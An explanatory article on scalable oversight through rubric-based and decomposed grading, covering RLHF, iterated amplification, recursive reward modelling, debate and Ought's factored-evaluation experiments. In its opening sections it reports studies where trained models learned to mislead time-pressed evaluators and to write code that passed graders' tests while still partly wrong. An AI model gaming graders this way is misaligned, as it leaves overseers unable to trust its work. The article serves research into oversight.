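# Rubric-based and decomposed grading as scalable oversight of AI model outputs

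## What is rubric-based grading, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Rubric-based grading means scoring a piece of work against a written list of criteria, called a rubric, instead of giving it a single overall mark. The grader, which papers also call a judge, rater or verifier, can be a person or another AI model. The practice comes from educational testing, and AI researchers have adopted it for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, first to compare models and more recently to train them.

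Rubrics are one form of decomposed grading, in which the grader answers several smaller questions about the work and a rule turns the answers into a verdict. In holistic grading, the grader reads the whole work and forms one judgement. When a teacher grades essays, the choice between the two largely affects how consistent the grades are. The choice matters more for AI, because language models learn much of their behaviour from graders' judgements and increasingly produce work that graders cannot judge well.

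### Learning from approval

Language models first learn to continue text, and with only that training they often give untruthful, toxic or unhelpful answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described what became the standard remedy. People ranked a model's outputs, and the researchers used the rankings to tune the model by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and adjusts it towards those that scored well. People preferred the outputs of the resulting model, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

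People are too slow and too expensive to score every output a model produces during training, so a second model learns to imitate their evaluations. The first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Researchers call the first model the policy and the second model's score the proxy reward, because the score stands in for the quality people want.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things that training on human feedback tends to blur. The first is what people truly want, such as a correct answer, which may take several experts with no time limit to establish. The second is what individual evaluators approve when they are short of time. The third is the proxy reward, which copies those evaluators' judgments and inherits their weaknesses. When these differ, reward hacking becomes possible: the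 policy can raise its proxy reward without improving what people truly want, or while making it worse. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because an error that graders miss scores as well as a correct answer, and training favours whatever scores well.

Wen and colleagues measured the effect on models of about seven billion parameters, which were small even at the time. For questions about a long passage, evaluators saw the model's argument and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. For programming tasks, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. After training, the approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, but correctness barely changed. In one of the reading set-ups, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65%.

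The programming half comes closer to grading by checklist. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests to check each program, so the researchers rewarded the policy for passing the two simplest tests available. The policy learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but were still partly wrong and were harder to read. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31% to 46%. However, much of the evaluators' difficulty came from the time limit, since people without one had already settled the right answers to the reading questions. The study therefore only approximates oversight by evaluators who lack the knowledge to judge an answer.

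Lay people reading medical advice are an example of the second kind of reader. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed answers to questions from a telemedicine site to about a hundred lay people. The participants judged 87% of the AI answers that physicians had rated low in accuracy to be valid, compared with 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers and 81% of the answers doctors had written. Those AI answers came from GPT-3, and newer evidence is more mixed. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 adults about five pieces of inaccurate chatbot advice, and a majority rejected three of them. Acceptance ranged from 11% for advice on heartburn to 36% for advice on a headache with visual disturbance, though the researchers, rather than a clinician, decided which advice was inaccurate. Lay readers can catch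 many errors, but they catch some kinds much less often than others. This makes them poor graders to train a model against, because training pushes the model towards the errors they miss.

### Oversight that scales

Scalable oversight is the general name for both this problem and attempts to solve it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions. Amodei and colleagues, who described the problem in 2016, asked how to make limited human supervision go far enough to train a model well. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), asked how to supervise a system that may be better than its supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. Both problems can occur at once. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, which can work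 faster than anyone can review and also outside the reviewer's expertise.

The competence problem is harder because hiring more reviewers does not fix it. The term "scalable oversight" now usually refers to methods for addressing this problem, which let people, or weaker models, supervise AI whose work they could not reliably judge unaided. Bowman and colleagues illustrate it with an example from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a group of non-clinicians tries to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice without consulting clinicians or the medical literature. They might accept only answers that the model gives consistently and supports with reasonable-sounding evidence, but this is not guaranteed to work. Proposals for doing better have circulated for years, but as of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reported no known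 documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Two ways to take an answer apart

Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a chatbot what he can safely take for a sore knee and a heavy cold. The reply is a thousand words long, and a grader with no medical training has to judge how good it is.

A holistic grader reads a model's reply, finds it thorough and calm, and gives it eight out of ten. If the reply is dangerous, the score doesn't show where. Shan and Shao (2026) argue in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that single-number rewards in general are opaque, so it is hard to see why one response scored high and another low.

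One alternative is to split quality into criteria. Is the reply accurate, is it complete, is it safe? A rubric for this particular question might contain:

- warns that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding;
- names signs of bleeding that call for urgent care, such as black stools;
- gives the maximum daily dose of any painkiller it recommends;
- tells the man to stop taking warfarin without consulting his doctor (this one counts against the reply).

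The grader marks each criterion as met or not met, and a weighted sum turns the marks into a score. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, this score serves as the proxy reward during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) explains the appeal of rubrics in fields such as medicine and science, where there is often no final answer to check by machine. Quality in these fields also has several dimensions, including correctness, completeness, relevance and safety. A rubric spells out these dimensions, which a single overall rating leaves implicit.

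In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) require a rubric to state its criteria in words, organise them, divide them into independent units, and make each one checkable in a way that another grader could reproduce. They also distinguish rubrics by granularity. An analytic rubric scores a few broad dimensions, such as accuracy and completeness, each on its own scale. An atomic rubric, like the list above, reduces every criterion to a yes-or-no question. The more granular the rubric, the less medical knowledge the grader needs, because the rubric's writer has already supplied it. The writer had to know that ibuprofen matters here, but checking whether the reply mentions it takes only careful reading.

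The other alternative is to split the reply's claims into sub-questions. The reply's main advice might be to take paracetamol for the knee and avoid ibuprofen. That advice is right only if ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding for people on warfarin, paracetamol at ordinary doses is much safer for them, and nothing else the man mentioned rules paracetamol out. The grader can look up the first two in a patient leaflet and check the third against the man's message. If any of these is still too hard to check, the grader can split it again.

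These two kinds of decomposition catch different faults. Rubric criteria can miss bad reasoning in a reply that includes every required warning, while sub-questions about the reasoning can miss that a well-reasoned reply leaves out the warning about black stools. Criteria usually come from outside the reply, often before it is written, and a reply that misses one loses some points. Sub-questions come from the reply's own argument, where one false step can invalidate the conclusion.

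Chen and colleagues make a related distinction between rubrics that assess a finished output and rubrics that assess each step of the reasoning behind it. The second kind is meant to catch correct answers reached by faulty logic. Shan and Shao observe that step-by-step grading requires work that divides into meaningful steps. A proof can be divided this way, but a doctor's sense that a patient looks unwell may not be.

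### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and hard ones

How much a grader needs this kind of help depends on the task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute paper on whether AI can be trusted to automate safety research, places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it.

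A task can be fuzzy and still easy to supervise. Few people could define exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but almost anyone can tell whether a picture has a bus in it. Bowkis and colleagues say the same of much ordinary writing, since people can judge it reliably enough to train a model on their judgements. Jan Leike, who works on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, gives other examples in a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People can judge which of two replies is less offensive, or whether an AI agent harmed someone over a long series of actions. Developers can pay people to answer such questions for now, but Leike expects that to stop working eventually.

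The problem arises on what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A developer can reduce random errors by averaging over more graders, but if graders all tend towards the same mistake, adding more only makes the mistake look better supported. The paper's example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed must carry light, despite a lack of evidence for it.

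Graders can sometimes judge an output by its later results. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, notes that a company culture document is hard to grade, but its effect might show up in profit. For the man on warfarin, the later result might be a haemorrhage, so waiting for it is not an acceptable way to grade the reply. His case is still useful to researchers because it is hard for a lay person to grade and much easier for a doctor. A study can have lay people grade with a new method and then ask doctors how well they did. Bowkis and colleagues recommend testing oversight methods on tasks like this.

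A rubric can be seen as an attempt to make a fuzzy task crisper. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though scalable oversight research at Anthropic focused on them for much of 2025. For areas of alignment research that still lack a measure of progress, Leike suggests writing a rubric carefully, optimising against it and refining it until it is sufficiently hard to hack. The rubric needs refining because the underlying task remains fuzzy even when the criteria are crisp, so a policy can gain points without doing better work.

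### What decomposed grading assumes

Both kinds of decomposition rest on three assumptions, and each has its own way of failing.

Rubric-based grading depends on the parts of a task being easier to judge than the whole. This differs from the familiar idea that judging is easier than doing, which has exceptions. Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, remarks that signing your name is easier than working out whether a given scribble is your signature. Bowkis and colleagues accept that experts will still disagree about some parts of a hard task. Splitting the task still helps if people judge each part more reliably than they would have judged the whole, but how far that holds for research is an open question. Where it does not hold, the grader misapplies a criterion. For example, the rubric might require the reply on warfarin to warn about ibuprofen. If the reply says only that "some painkillers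 do not mix with blood thinners", a grader might mark the criterion as met because the reply covers the right topic.

The rubric's criteria must also cover what matters. Suppose the reply meets every criterion but also recommends St John's wort to lift the man's mood, a herbal remedy that can weaken the effect of warfarin. The rubric omits herbal remedies, so even a perfect grader awards full marks. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish this failure from the grader's own mistakes. The distinction matters because a stronger grader can reduce those mistakes but can't fix an incomplete rubric by applying it correctly.

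Finally, it must be possible to combine the judgements correctly. Suppose the reply recommends paracetamol tablets for the knee, up to four grams a day, and a hot lemon powder for the cold, up to four sachets a day. The grader checks each dose against its packet and finds it within the limit. But each sachet contains a gram of paracetamol, so a man who follows the advice in full could take eight grams a day, twice the adult maximum. Both checks are correct, but the grader was not asked about the combined dose, so a dangerous reply passes.

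## How could people supervise work too hard for them to judge whole?

The main proposals for supervising AI through decomposition date from 2018. They differ in who chooses the sub-questions, who answers them and who combines the answers, but they all ultimately rely on a person to judge the smallest pieces.

### Thinking in small pieces

The proposals are based on a hypothesis called factored cognition, which Andreas Stuhlmüller of the non-profit research group Ought presented in 2018. It holds that people can split hard thinking into what Ought's *Factored Cognition* calls "many small and mostly independent tasks".

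Ought explains the idea with a thought experiment. A person with a computer and 15 minutes can look up facts, do sums and weigh a few considerations, but can't answer a question from a branch of physics they have never heard of. The person then gets 100 assistants, each a copy of the person who also has only 15 minutes but works so fast that the answer arrives at once. If every assistant also has 100 assistants, 10,100 of them can work on the question, and a third layer takes the number past a million. None of them starts out knowing more than the original person, and it is an open question what they could all work out together.

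In Ought's experiments, real people took the place of the copies. Each participant received one question, could take notes and ask sub-questions, and then replied. A different participant answered each sub-question without seeing the rest of the tree of questions. Arithmetic splits up easily this way because a long multiplication breaks into shorter ones and some additions. In principle, the tree can run any computer program, since each participant can carry out one step and pass on the rest. So if the method fails on a problem, it is because people working briefly and in isolation could not work out which steps to take.

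Decomposition is appealing for oversight because a supervisor who could never follow a whole argument might still be able to confirm that each step is sound. This assumes that people can work well on one piece without knowing its purpose, and that whoever wrote each sub-question included everything relevant.

### Iterated amplification

No one can hire a million people to answer one question. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed putting a model in the assistants' place, a method they called iterated amplification. Training repeats four steps:

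1. A person takes a question, puts a sub-question to the model and reads its answer. After a fixed number of sub-questions, the person answers the original question.
2. A second model learns from these records to imitate the person, both in choosing sub-questions and in combining the answers.
3. The imitator and the main model together answer many more questions than the person would have time for.
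4. The main model learns to predict those answers directly, without going through the sub-questions.

At first, the main model answers at random and can't help the person, so it can learn to answer only the questions the person can answer alone. The person can then use it for simple sub-questions and so answer slightly harder questions, which the model learns to answer too.

X₀ is the untrained model, and Amplify(X) is a person working with copies of a model X. Training aims for X₁ ≈ Amplify(X₀), then X₂ ≈ Amplify(X₁), and so on. If the person asks ten sub-questions each time, X₃ approximates a person with ten assistants who each have ten assistants of their own, a team of 111, but X₃ is a single model that answers in one go. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this version imitative amplification, because the model learns by copying the team. Christiano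 and colleagues expected many important applications to use the team's judgement as a reward instead, which would make amplification a way of grading.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. The person choosing might ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost splits into construction, maintenance and disruption, and construction cost splits again until someone only has to find comparable projects and see what they cost. The person still has to decide how much money a shorter wait is worth. The researchers hoped the model would learn such value judgements from how the person combined the answers.

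Their experiments were much simpler, using five algorithmic puzzles and a hand-written program in place of the person. In one puzzle, the model had to use a rule for shuffling up to 64 items to work out where an item would end up after many shuffles. To find an item's place after 40 shuffles, the program asked the model where it would be after 20, and then where an item starting from that place would be after 20 more. The model learned all five puzzles almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. The program had to demonstrate its part only 6,000 to 24,000 times per puzzle, while training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

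The experiments showed that a model can learn a skill from decompositions alone, without being told the right answers. They did not test whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks, a limit that Christiano and colleagues acknowledged. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the work, described the idea as in its very early stages.

In amplification, a person coordinating several copies of the model only has to do somewhat better than one copy alone, since even a 10% improvement gives the model something to learn from. Being reliable is harder, because the model also copies the person's mistakes and then uses them in larger answers. Even in the puzzles, accuracy fell slightly from one level to the next, because a harder question needed several correct sub-answers. If an answer needs ten sub-answers and each is independently right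 99% of the time, all ten are right only about 90% of the time.

### Recursive reward modelling

A model that learns from a reward can find solutions that its supervisors could not have demonstrated, as long as they can recognise a good one. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues, then mostly at DeepMind, proposed extending this to work that people cannot evaluate unaided. People first train an assistant on a task they can judge for themselves, using a learned model of their evaluations as the reward. The assistant then helps them evaluate the work of a second, more capable model, which helps them evaluate a third.

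Suppose developers want to train a model to write fantasy novels. Reading a novel for every training example would take far too long, so AI assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do each of these narrower jobs, so people can train the assistants in the ordinary way. The result resembles a rubric with a separate assistant for each criterion.

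The proposal assumes that for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues note that this fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer "yes" is as hard as answering the question. They expect the assumption to hold if the model must also explain its answer, since checking an explanation is usually easier than coming up with one.

As with a rubric, the list of aspects must include everything that matters, or the novelist model may neglect whatever no assistant checks. The suggested remedy is to have one model propose how to divide the evaluation and another look for missing aspects. This helps only if the second model can identify what is missing, or if people later notice the effects of the omission.

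As the chain grows, people evaluate less themselves and rely more on the assistants. The people at the bottom must judge narrow tasks accurately, and those further up must know when to trust the reports they receive. Leike and colleagues left open whether mistakes would accumulate. If developers could keep mistakes within bounds, they could justify trusting the last model with an argument like a proof by induction, in which the first model is sound and each sound model makes it possible to train another. That argument fails if small mistakes grow at each step.

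### Debate

Someone still has to think of the right sub-questions. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), an opposing model does this, and it is rewarded for finding the weakest point. Two models, which can be copies of each other, receive a question and state their answers. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train the models by having them play this zero-sum game repeatedly, much as programs learn Go by playing themselves. After training, the model can answer without a debate.

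Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska, and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. Neither lists the beaches, temperatures or other possible destinations.

The full case for any answer is a tree of every argument, every reply and every reply to a reply, which may be far too large for a person to read. A debate follows only one path through this tree. But if both debaters are strong, each steers towards the branch where the other is weakest, so the result on that branch is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a beginner can learn something about two Go professionals by watching one game and counting the final score.

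In a debate, an opponent could have caught the double dose of paracetamol in the reply to the man on warfarin. The opponent would only have had to point out that the lemon powder contains paracetamol too, which the grader could have confirmed from the packet.

A larger example shows how much work a debate can save the judge. Suppose a debater claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a million. The opponent asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. The first debater then divides that half again. After about 20 rounds a single number remains, and the judge has only had to do some addition and check whether that number is prime, instead of counting all the primes.

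Irving and colleagues generalize the point with an analogy from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems need. Let H be a judge that quickly answers yes or no. If a model submits an answer x to a question q and nobody objects, the method can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning "is there an answer that the judge accepts?" These questions form the class NP. If an opponent can raise an objection y, the method can also settle questions of the form ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning "is there an answer that the judge accepts whatever the objection?" Each further round adds another ∃ or ∀. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem assumes perfect play and a judge who applies the rules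 without error, so it shows what debate could achieve in principle but little about human judges.

The paper's only formal experiment used a small image classifier as the judge instead of a person. The classifier had to identify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset, after seeing only a few pixels of each image. When it saw six pixels picked at random from the digit's strokes, it was right 59.4% of the time. Irving and colleagues then had two debaters, which could see the whole image, take turns revealing six pixels in total. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false digit it had named in advance. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images, but on only 74.4% when its opponent did not have to commit to a particular false digit. The dishonest debater could choose misleading pixels but could not invent them, so the experiment tested selective evidence but not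 the false statements that a debate in words would allow.

Debate in natural language depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The judge doesn't have to understand the whole subject, but must rule correctly on the last disputed point, even when the true answer contradicts the judge's beliefs. In a technical debate, that point may be an inference full of unfamiliar terms. The judge must also let one refuted point decide the debate, even if the loser made a more appealing point elsewhere.

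Irving and colleagues list these as reasons to worry and call for experiments on them. They also doubt that following one path works well when a conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence. A debater can summarise the evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of it, but this works cleanly only when the pieces combine in a simple way, such as by addition. Later research found that debate also struggles with arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate. It also produced new protocols, such as the one in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), and trials with language models, such as *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024).

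### Splitting the work or splitting the check

People can divide up the task itself or only the evaluation of a finished answer. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) calls these factored generation and factored evaluation. In factored generation, participants asked "What are all of the nouns in the sentence below?" would divide up the search and produce a list. In factored evaluation, they would receive two proposed answers, such as "dog" and "cat", and divide up the work of deciding which is better.

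Ought worked on factored generation, which builds answers out of small steps, until March 2019 and then switched to evaluation. It had found that generating an answer to any interesting question required an enormous tree of steps. Checking an answer is also often easier than producing one, as with a completed Sudoku. If experts or AI systems can already produce good answers, there is no need to rebuild their abilities from small steps, as long as someone can check the results.

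The remaining reason concerned training. A record of people generating an answer demonstrates good behaviour but doesn't show how bad a departure from it would be, which matters when a model can't copy people exactly. An evaluation provides this information by identifying the better of two answers, and developers can use that judgement as a reward.

Ought tested factored evaluation on reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. A judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters, too few to cover the whole review. Two experts who had read the whole review proposed different answers, and one of them was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question started a new round in which another judge chose between the two experts' replies and could ask further questions. The experts could lie about anything except quotations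 from the review and where they appeared.

By October 2019 Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably. Participants made avoidable mistakes, so Ought began giving the same sub-question to several people and taking a vote. The trees still grew large after the switch to evaluation. In an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a verdict. Ought responded by letting the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest, which resembles debate. Its next experiment, published in 2020, showed each participant one step of a completed argument.

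### A trial on whole books

In an early large trial at OpenAI, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise entire books, most of them novels, as reported in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. Their paid evaluators took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks the researchers gave them instead.

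A simple program cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarised each one. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13 for the model to summarise again, and repeated this until one summary covered the book. For context, the model also received as many of the preceding summaries as would fit. Evaluators supervised individual summarising tasks by writing example summaries for the model to imitate and comparing pairs of its attempts. A reward model learned from their choices. The evaluators judged each summary only against the text the model had received. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of other summaries.

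This combined several of the 2018 ideas. Wu and colleagues described it as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task. It also counts as recursive reward modelling, because the lower summaries help people evaluate the higher ones.

For the final test, the researchers chose 40 popular books published in 2020, after GPT-3's training data ended. Two evaluators read each book in full, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes received these scores too, but on average the model's summaries were significantly worse.

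Summaries of whole books also scored well below the model's work on any of the separate tasks, partly because errors low in the tree carried through to the top. An evaluator who compared a summary with its input could approve it as faithful even if the input was already wrong. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let evaluators consult the original text, but the models of the time could take in too little text at once, and the change would have made the evaluators' work harder. They also found that evaluators agreed less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Pieces higher in the tree were therefore harder to judge than lower ones, although the two were similar in length.

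Other faults came from splitting the books into passages. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw the passage without the rest of the chapter and reported a marriage proposal. Across the test books, it often confused characters and attributed actions to the wrong person. Many summaries read like lists of events and missed the point of the story. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* left out his presidency.

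The tree of summaries made some errors easier to find, because a reader could often trace a doubtful statement down through it to the original passage. Tracing did not reveal omissions, which left no statement to start from.

### Questions that may not factor

Critics doubted early on that hard questions would divide so neatly. The physics question in Ought's thought experiment was what a field theory looks like when supersymmetry is spontaneously broken. Just understanding this question takes years of study, so a person with 15 minutes can't tell which sub-questions would help, and someone who can tell may already be close to the answer.

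Stuhlmüller saw a similar difficulty in an exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A reader who has worked through the earlier chapters has concepts and hunches that are hard to pass on in a short note. For hard decompositions in general, Stuhlmüller proposed using part of the tree of sub-questions to plan the rest. One participant asks what approach to take, and a later sub-question is what that approach yields. This moves the difficulty to the planning question, which may be easier but must still be broken into sub-questions.

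Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of advanced AI, objected on safety grounds in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. People who each carry out a small part of an advanced calculation may have no idea whether the system is using it for good or harm, so the whole system can behave badly even if every participant means well. His overall complaint was that Christiano's answers to individual objections seemed to make other difficulties worse, and that no single concrete design appeared to meet all the requirements at once.

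The book summaries partly support these doubts. When summarizing an early chapter of a mystery, the model may leave out a detail that turns out to matter only at the end. All six non-fiction books in the test ranked among the 11 with the highest average ratings, perhaps because non-fiction depends less on such connections, though Wu and colleagues caution that this is not strong evidence. They suggest that a model could learn to divide books more sensibly than a program that cuts them by length, but they doubt this would solve every case, because a novel can build up love or resentment through hints that are each too slight to include in a chapter summary.

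## What happened when people graded one piece at a time?

The most direct way to test decomposed grading is to show each grader only one step of an argument. Ought ran such a test after its trials with music reviews and published the results in January 2020. Later studies let people see the whole task and used a language model to split it up. In some of these studies, the model also answered some of the pieces.

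### One step of an argument

Ought used Roger Ebert's film reviews. An Ought employee read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The employee then had to argue for the claim, even if it was false, by building a claim tree. This is an argument laid out as a main claim, the subclaims that support it and the evidence for each, which here meant quotations from the review. A second person added rebuttals, which also had to be quotations.

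The graders never saw the review. Some saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely that subclaim was to be true. At least four people graded each step, and a claim passed only if every step in its tree passed. In debate, by contrast, the judge usually reads the whole exchange before deciding.

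Ought compared trees of three depths. At depth 0, graders saw only the claim, so Ought could test whether they could guess the answer without evidence. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the tree also had subclaims, and graders had an average of 4.2 steps to check. The analysis covered 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones.

In the results, precision is the share of passed claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that passed, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right. Ought cared most about precision because it most wanted to avoid passing false claims.

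| Depth | What the graders saw | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The claim alone | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | The claim and quotations | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | One step of a tree with subclaims | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The perfect precision at depth 0 means little, because only two claims passed. At depth 2, 11 claims passed and 10 of them were true, but the other 14 true claims failed. Rejecting every claim would have been 51% accurate, so 69% is a modest improvement.

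Even these figures are inflated, because Ought chose its rule for turning the graders' probabilities into a pass or a fail after seeing the data. The rule set which grader's estimate to use, from the most sceptical to the most trusting, and how high that estimate had to be. Ought chose both separately for each depth, to get the highest recall with precision above 80%. At depth 2, the chosen rule in effect took the most sceptical grader's estimate and failed the step if it was below 23%. Under a more ordinary rule, which took the 25th percentile of the estimates and required at least 50%, precision fell to 60% and accuracy to 59%.

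The choice of rule mattered so much because graders often disagreed widely about the same step. Ought also could not show that depth 2 worked better than depth 1, although some depth-2 graders had more text to read. This leaves open whether further splitting lets people handle harder questions, as factored cognition requires. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Owain_Evans, 2020) announced the results on an online forum. Wei Dai later commented there that the results did not seem very conclusive and, having found no newer update, asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had talked about.

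### How small errors reject true claims

Recall was low partly because every step had to pass. Suppose graders accept a valid step 90% of the time and their mistakes on different steps are independent. A true claim with 4.2 steps then passes with probability 0.9^4.2, or about 64%, so more than a third of true claims fail despite having valid arguments. If graders accepted valid steps about 81% of the time, that alone would produce the recall of 0.42 that Ought measured.

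The problem grows quickly with the size of the tree. Ought hoped to move on to trees of depth 5, which could support claims about whole collections of books. If each claim had as many subclaims as in the experiment, graders would have to check about 150 steps. They would have to accept valid steps 99.93% of the time for 90% of true claims to pass.

A more lenient rule accepts more true claims but also more false ones. Under the 25th-percentile rule, recall rose to 0.50, but two in five accepted claims were false.

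### Evidence that was not there

Ought examined nine false claims that passed under the 25th-percentile rule. In eight, graders had failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing.

One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached a global audience despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements, emphasised its criticism of Chinese communism, described its politically charged reception and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. None of these establishes that the reviewer was glad about the political statement in particular, though together they sound convincing. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The person writing rebuttals could see this but was allowed to use only quotations, and could not show the gap in the argument by quoting the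 review.

In other cases, the missing evidence was in the review but too spread out to quote. One false claim was that a film's characters were high-school activists, supported by quotations in which the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats". Various remarks in the review, including one that a character had graduated from college, showed that the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. Rebuttal quotations could be only 200 characters long, while a review might run to 5,000.

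By Ought's account, many of the false claims had a more than 60% chance of being true given only a supporting quotation, but less than a 10% chance given the whole review as well. A grader who sees only the quotation and thinks the claim is probably true is reasoning well from the available evidence, so more careful reasoning would not fix the mistake.

Graders also tended to believe what they read. For most steps, their average estimate of the chance that the claim was true was above 50%, even when it was false. This makes omissions especially hard to catch, because a grader has to notice what is missing without being prompted. A rubric can prompt the grader, as the criterion about ibuprofen did for the reply to the man on warfarin.

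True claims could fail for a similar reason. One reviewer praised a film by describing the small cruelties its heroine suffers, such as a stranger in a bar spoiling the plot of her new book. The paragraph as a whole is favourable, but no single sentence gives much evidence of the film's quality. Of the 12 true claims that failed, six failed partly because the evidence was indirect in this way.

Ought suggested letting people write rebuttals in their own words and making each step simpler, but had not tested either change. The results may not apply to many other arguments. Ought's employees knew the purpose of the experiment and chose claims that suited trees of depth 2. The claims also needed only short inferences from the text.

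### Programmers and model-written code

People do much better when they can see all the pieces. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave programmers faulty GPT-4 solutions to competition problems and asked them to repair the code. This study was separate from their work on misled evaluators. Repairing a program involves more than grading it, but both require finding what is wrong.

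Before the programmers started, a model rewrote each solution as small functions, each with a description of its subtask. Automatic tests checked that the rewritten program still behaved like the original, including its faults. The programmers also had the full problem and some sample tests, so they could look at one function at a time and still know what the program was for.

Thirty people spent a total of 177 hours on the work. Eleven were experts, including six medallists in national or international programming contests. The other 19 could solve medium problems on the practice site LeetCode but rarely the hard ones. On the 30 test problems, non-experts fully repaired 30% of the programs with the original code and 63.3% with the divided code. Experts fully repaired 56.7% with the original code and 90% with the divided code. Non-experts also took 12 minutes instead of 40 to get programs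 that passed 68% of the tests on average.

Non-experts with the divided code therefore did slightly better than experts without it, which is the goal of scalable oversight. But both groups gained 33.3 percentage points from the division, so the gap between them stayed the same. The non-experts were not true novices, and Wen and colleagues did not test programs with the subtle errors that people tend to overlook. Dividing the code helped mostly on hard problems and made little difference on problems that non-experts could repair in under 25 minutes.

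Some ways of dividing the code worked better than others. To find good ones, the researchers measured what they called assistive value:

η = ∫₀ᵀ eval(Aᵗ) dt

Here Aᵗ is the program after a person has worked on it for time t, and eval is the share of tests it passes. The value is high if people fix the program quickly and well. The researchers collected people's comments on what helped or hindered them, and gave the model five pairs of better and worse divisions to learn from. The resulting divisions helped people more than a fixed rule that turned every loop and conditional statement into its own function.

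One helpful technique was to put special cases into their own functions. In a problem about piles, the model wrote one function to check for empty piles and another to check for identical ones. With these cases separated, the programmers quickly noticed that a third was missing. Ought's graders had struggled with this kind of omission, but the programmers knew the whole problem and could compare the list of cases with its requirements.

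### When the assistant also gives an opinion

A model that divides up a task can usually suggest answers to the pieces too. This saves people work, but they can rely on the model too much, follow its mistakes and do worse than they would have alone.

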